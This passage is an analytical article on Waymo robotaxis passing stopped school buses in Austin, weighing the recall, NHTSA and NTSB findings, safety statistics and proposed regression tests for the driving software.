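In a letter on 5 November, Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Five of the 19 violations happened after that, and the district concluded that the updates weren't working. This doesn't quite follow, because Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November, three days before the installation was complete. Some of these cars may still have had the old software. Checking this requires the software version in each car at the time of its violation, which NHTSA later requested.

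The recall report contains a better reason to doubt that the update was enough. Waymo connects only 12 citations with the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. Austin had recorded 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven had another cause or had not been traced to this one. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's head of transportation said that some cars hadn't stopped first. That doesn't seem to fit a fault in which a car waits and then drives on because its software classifies it as being in the way. The November release also contained other improvements around school buses, but the report doesn't specify them.

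CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the violations continued and that the district had counted 20 by 1 December. Nine days later, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. All of them had received the update by 17 November, so the recall changed nothing in the cars, but it publicly recorded the fault and a remedy that NHTSA could check.

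The recall report describes the update's validation as successful but gives no number of tests and no pass mark. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent on 3 December, asked Waymo for its tests, its results and the criteria it used. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A company that doesn't answer such a letter fully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

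Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system has to define its pass criteria before testing. NHTSA asked Waymo for its criteria more than two months after the Atlanta incident. Criteria set in advance would have made it much easier to judge whether the update had passed, though they might not have prevented the fault, since a company can overlook school buses when it writes them.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed. Even a perfect test result would have been weak evidence. A car that illegally passes one in 500 stopped buses (an invented rate) has an 82% chance of getting through 100 encounters without a violation. A parking lot also lacks the side streets and impatient drivers that can make a real bus stop confusing.

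### A wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, a car broke the rule in a different way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't issue rules, describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

In Austin, an empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus. The assistant answered "No", although the stop arms were out, and the Waymo car drove on. A car behind it did the same.

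Waymo's November correction concerned cars making room without human input, so it didn't address this case. A test of the car's software alone would have recorded a correct stop and a sensible request for help, so the test also has to include the remote assistants, the question they see on the screen and the video they use to answer it.

The preliminary report doesn't explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer. The agency is still determining the probable cause of this and the other Austin incidents. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January, when the investigation opened, that it was expected to take 12 to 14 months.

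### Did the update work?

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five more than in November. If school holidays left about five and a half weeks of classes in between, the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about eight more. Even at that rate, there would be about a 17% chance of seeing five or fewer. Waymo said its performance had improved materially, and it may have, but the Austin counts up to January are too small to show it.

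In November 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall's fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

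Most of the incidents came after the update, but that period could cover most of a year, while the faulty software was widely deployed for only about two months. The longer period could have produced more incidents even at a lower rate. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The incidents do show that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after the update, whether because of the old fault or for other reasons.

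The several months without a citation in Waymo's reply are encouraging, particularly in Austin, where cameras catch nearly every illegal pass. In a city without such cameras, a car is cited only if somebody sees the pass and reports it. Schools are also closed for much of the summer, when the cars meet fewer school buses. To interpret Waymo's record, one would have to know how many stopped buses its cars met.

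### "No collisions occurred"

Waymo defended its overall record in December 2025, telling CBS News that its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. It also pointed out that none of the school bus incidents had led to a collision. Independent evidence on crashes is broadly favourable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, though 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

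None of this shows that the cars obey the law on stopping for school buses. An injury rate covers all of a car's driving, and encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny part of it. Suppose one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child. A fleet that illegally passes 100 buses a year would injure one child per century on average, and its injury statistics would look the same as those of a fleet that always stops. With a hundred times as many cars, it would injure one child a year.

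The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that the passes were safe. If the 24 passes were independent, the 95% upper limit on the collision risk is still 12% per pass. The true risk is surely far lower, but we know this from the cars' general ability to avoid pedestrians, not from the 24 passes.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer and the main author of UL 4600, raises another objection in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. If the failures were new, he argues, the company drove its earlier miles with different software, so those miles didn't predict how the new version would behave around school buses. The recall report supports him on this, because Waymo itself traces the fault to the August release.

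Waymo has also claimed to follow this rule better than human drivers. Koopman's rough estimate is that it is perhaps ten times worse. A critic in School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* puts the figure at 65 times, based on one in four Waymo vehicles having passed a bus illegally, compared with one in 263 ordinary vehicles. This comparison exaggerates the difference because a robotaxi is on the road for most of the day and meets far more buses than a commuter's car.

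The Austin figures allow a fairer but still inconclusive comparison. The district's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers. If that is a yearly figure, about 3,500 fell in the first half of the school year, and Waymo's 24 were about 0.7% of them. Waymo's cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. An answer to NHTSA's request for the number of encounters would supply one of the two counts needed to work out that share.

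A system can also be better than the average driver and still break the law, which requires every driver to stop for the bus. American drivers often break this rule, and Austin fines them for it. Koopman points out that a person who broke it dozens of times would probably lose their licence, while Waymo faced no comparable penalty from the state. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's software drives many cars at once and meets many more buses than one person could. But all the cars share the same fault, so a penalty for one car has little effect unless the company changes the whole fleet.

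### Whether to stop driving in the meantime

Austin's school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, though it has accepted limits in other cases. Waymo (2026) reports that after its cars had problems around freeway construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until it could find and deal with the causes.

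A reader of Koopman's post asked whether some failures in rare situations are acceptable if there are far fewer deaths and injuries overall. This is a good argument against taking the cars off the road, because Waymo's customers might have had more crashes with human drivers during those eight hours, and the total harm could have risen. But it doesn't justify leaving the software uncorrected, since a car can avoid crashes and also stop for school buses.

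Koopman replied that it will be years before anyone knows how robotaxis affect safety overall, and that until then society will compare them with human drivers incident by incident. That prediction about public opinion is plausible, but it doesn't settle what Waymo should have done. Waymo could also have chosen something less drastic. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses.

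### What to test after each change

*Regression testing* means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that everything that used to work still does. In August, Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users will do, and the cars then behaved incorrectly after stopping for a school bus. Repeating only the prediction tests would probably not have revealed this fault, so a change to one module calls for tests of the whole car's behaviour.

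Each change or incident in the Waymo case suggests a different test:

| Change or incident | What could go wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| August: new predictions of other road users | A waiting car decides it is in the way | Let the bus stand for anything from ten seconds to several minutes; the car must not pass it until the signals end |
| November: waiting for the bus takes priority | The car now blocks a bus that wants to leave | Run pairs of scenes that differ only in the bus's signals; the car waits in one and makes room in the other |
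| Later updates around school buses | Improving one situation makes another worse | Rerun all known violations, with other approach directions, traffic and weather |
| January: wrong answer from a remote assistant | The car trusts a person over its own sensors | Answer "No" while the stop arm is out; the car must stay put or ask again |

The test for the August release needs an oracle that keeps checking the car until the bus leaves. An oracle that records a pass as soon as the car stops would have missed the fault. LawBreaker's two formulas for yellow lights cover only the next two or three time steps, which would be much too short here.

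The January test needs to cover the assistants as well as the software. Testers should measure how often assistants answer wrongly when they see real video of school buses, including scenes in which other drivers ignore the signals. If the assistants get 1 answer in 200 wrong and the car always obeys, the car will break the law in at least 1 in 200 of the cases it asks about, however good its own perception is.

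When a simulation reruns a past violation with new software, the simulated road users must be able to react to the car. If they only repeated their recorded movements, the traffic behind would drive straight through the car when the new software kept it at a standstill.

The company should compare the results scene by scene, because a lower total can hide new failures. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 3,000 scenes, and the new one corrects 15 of these but fails 8 that the old one passed. The total falls from 20 failures to 13. If one of the 8 new failures involves a school bus with children getting off, the company should hold back the release until it has found out why the new version fails there.
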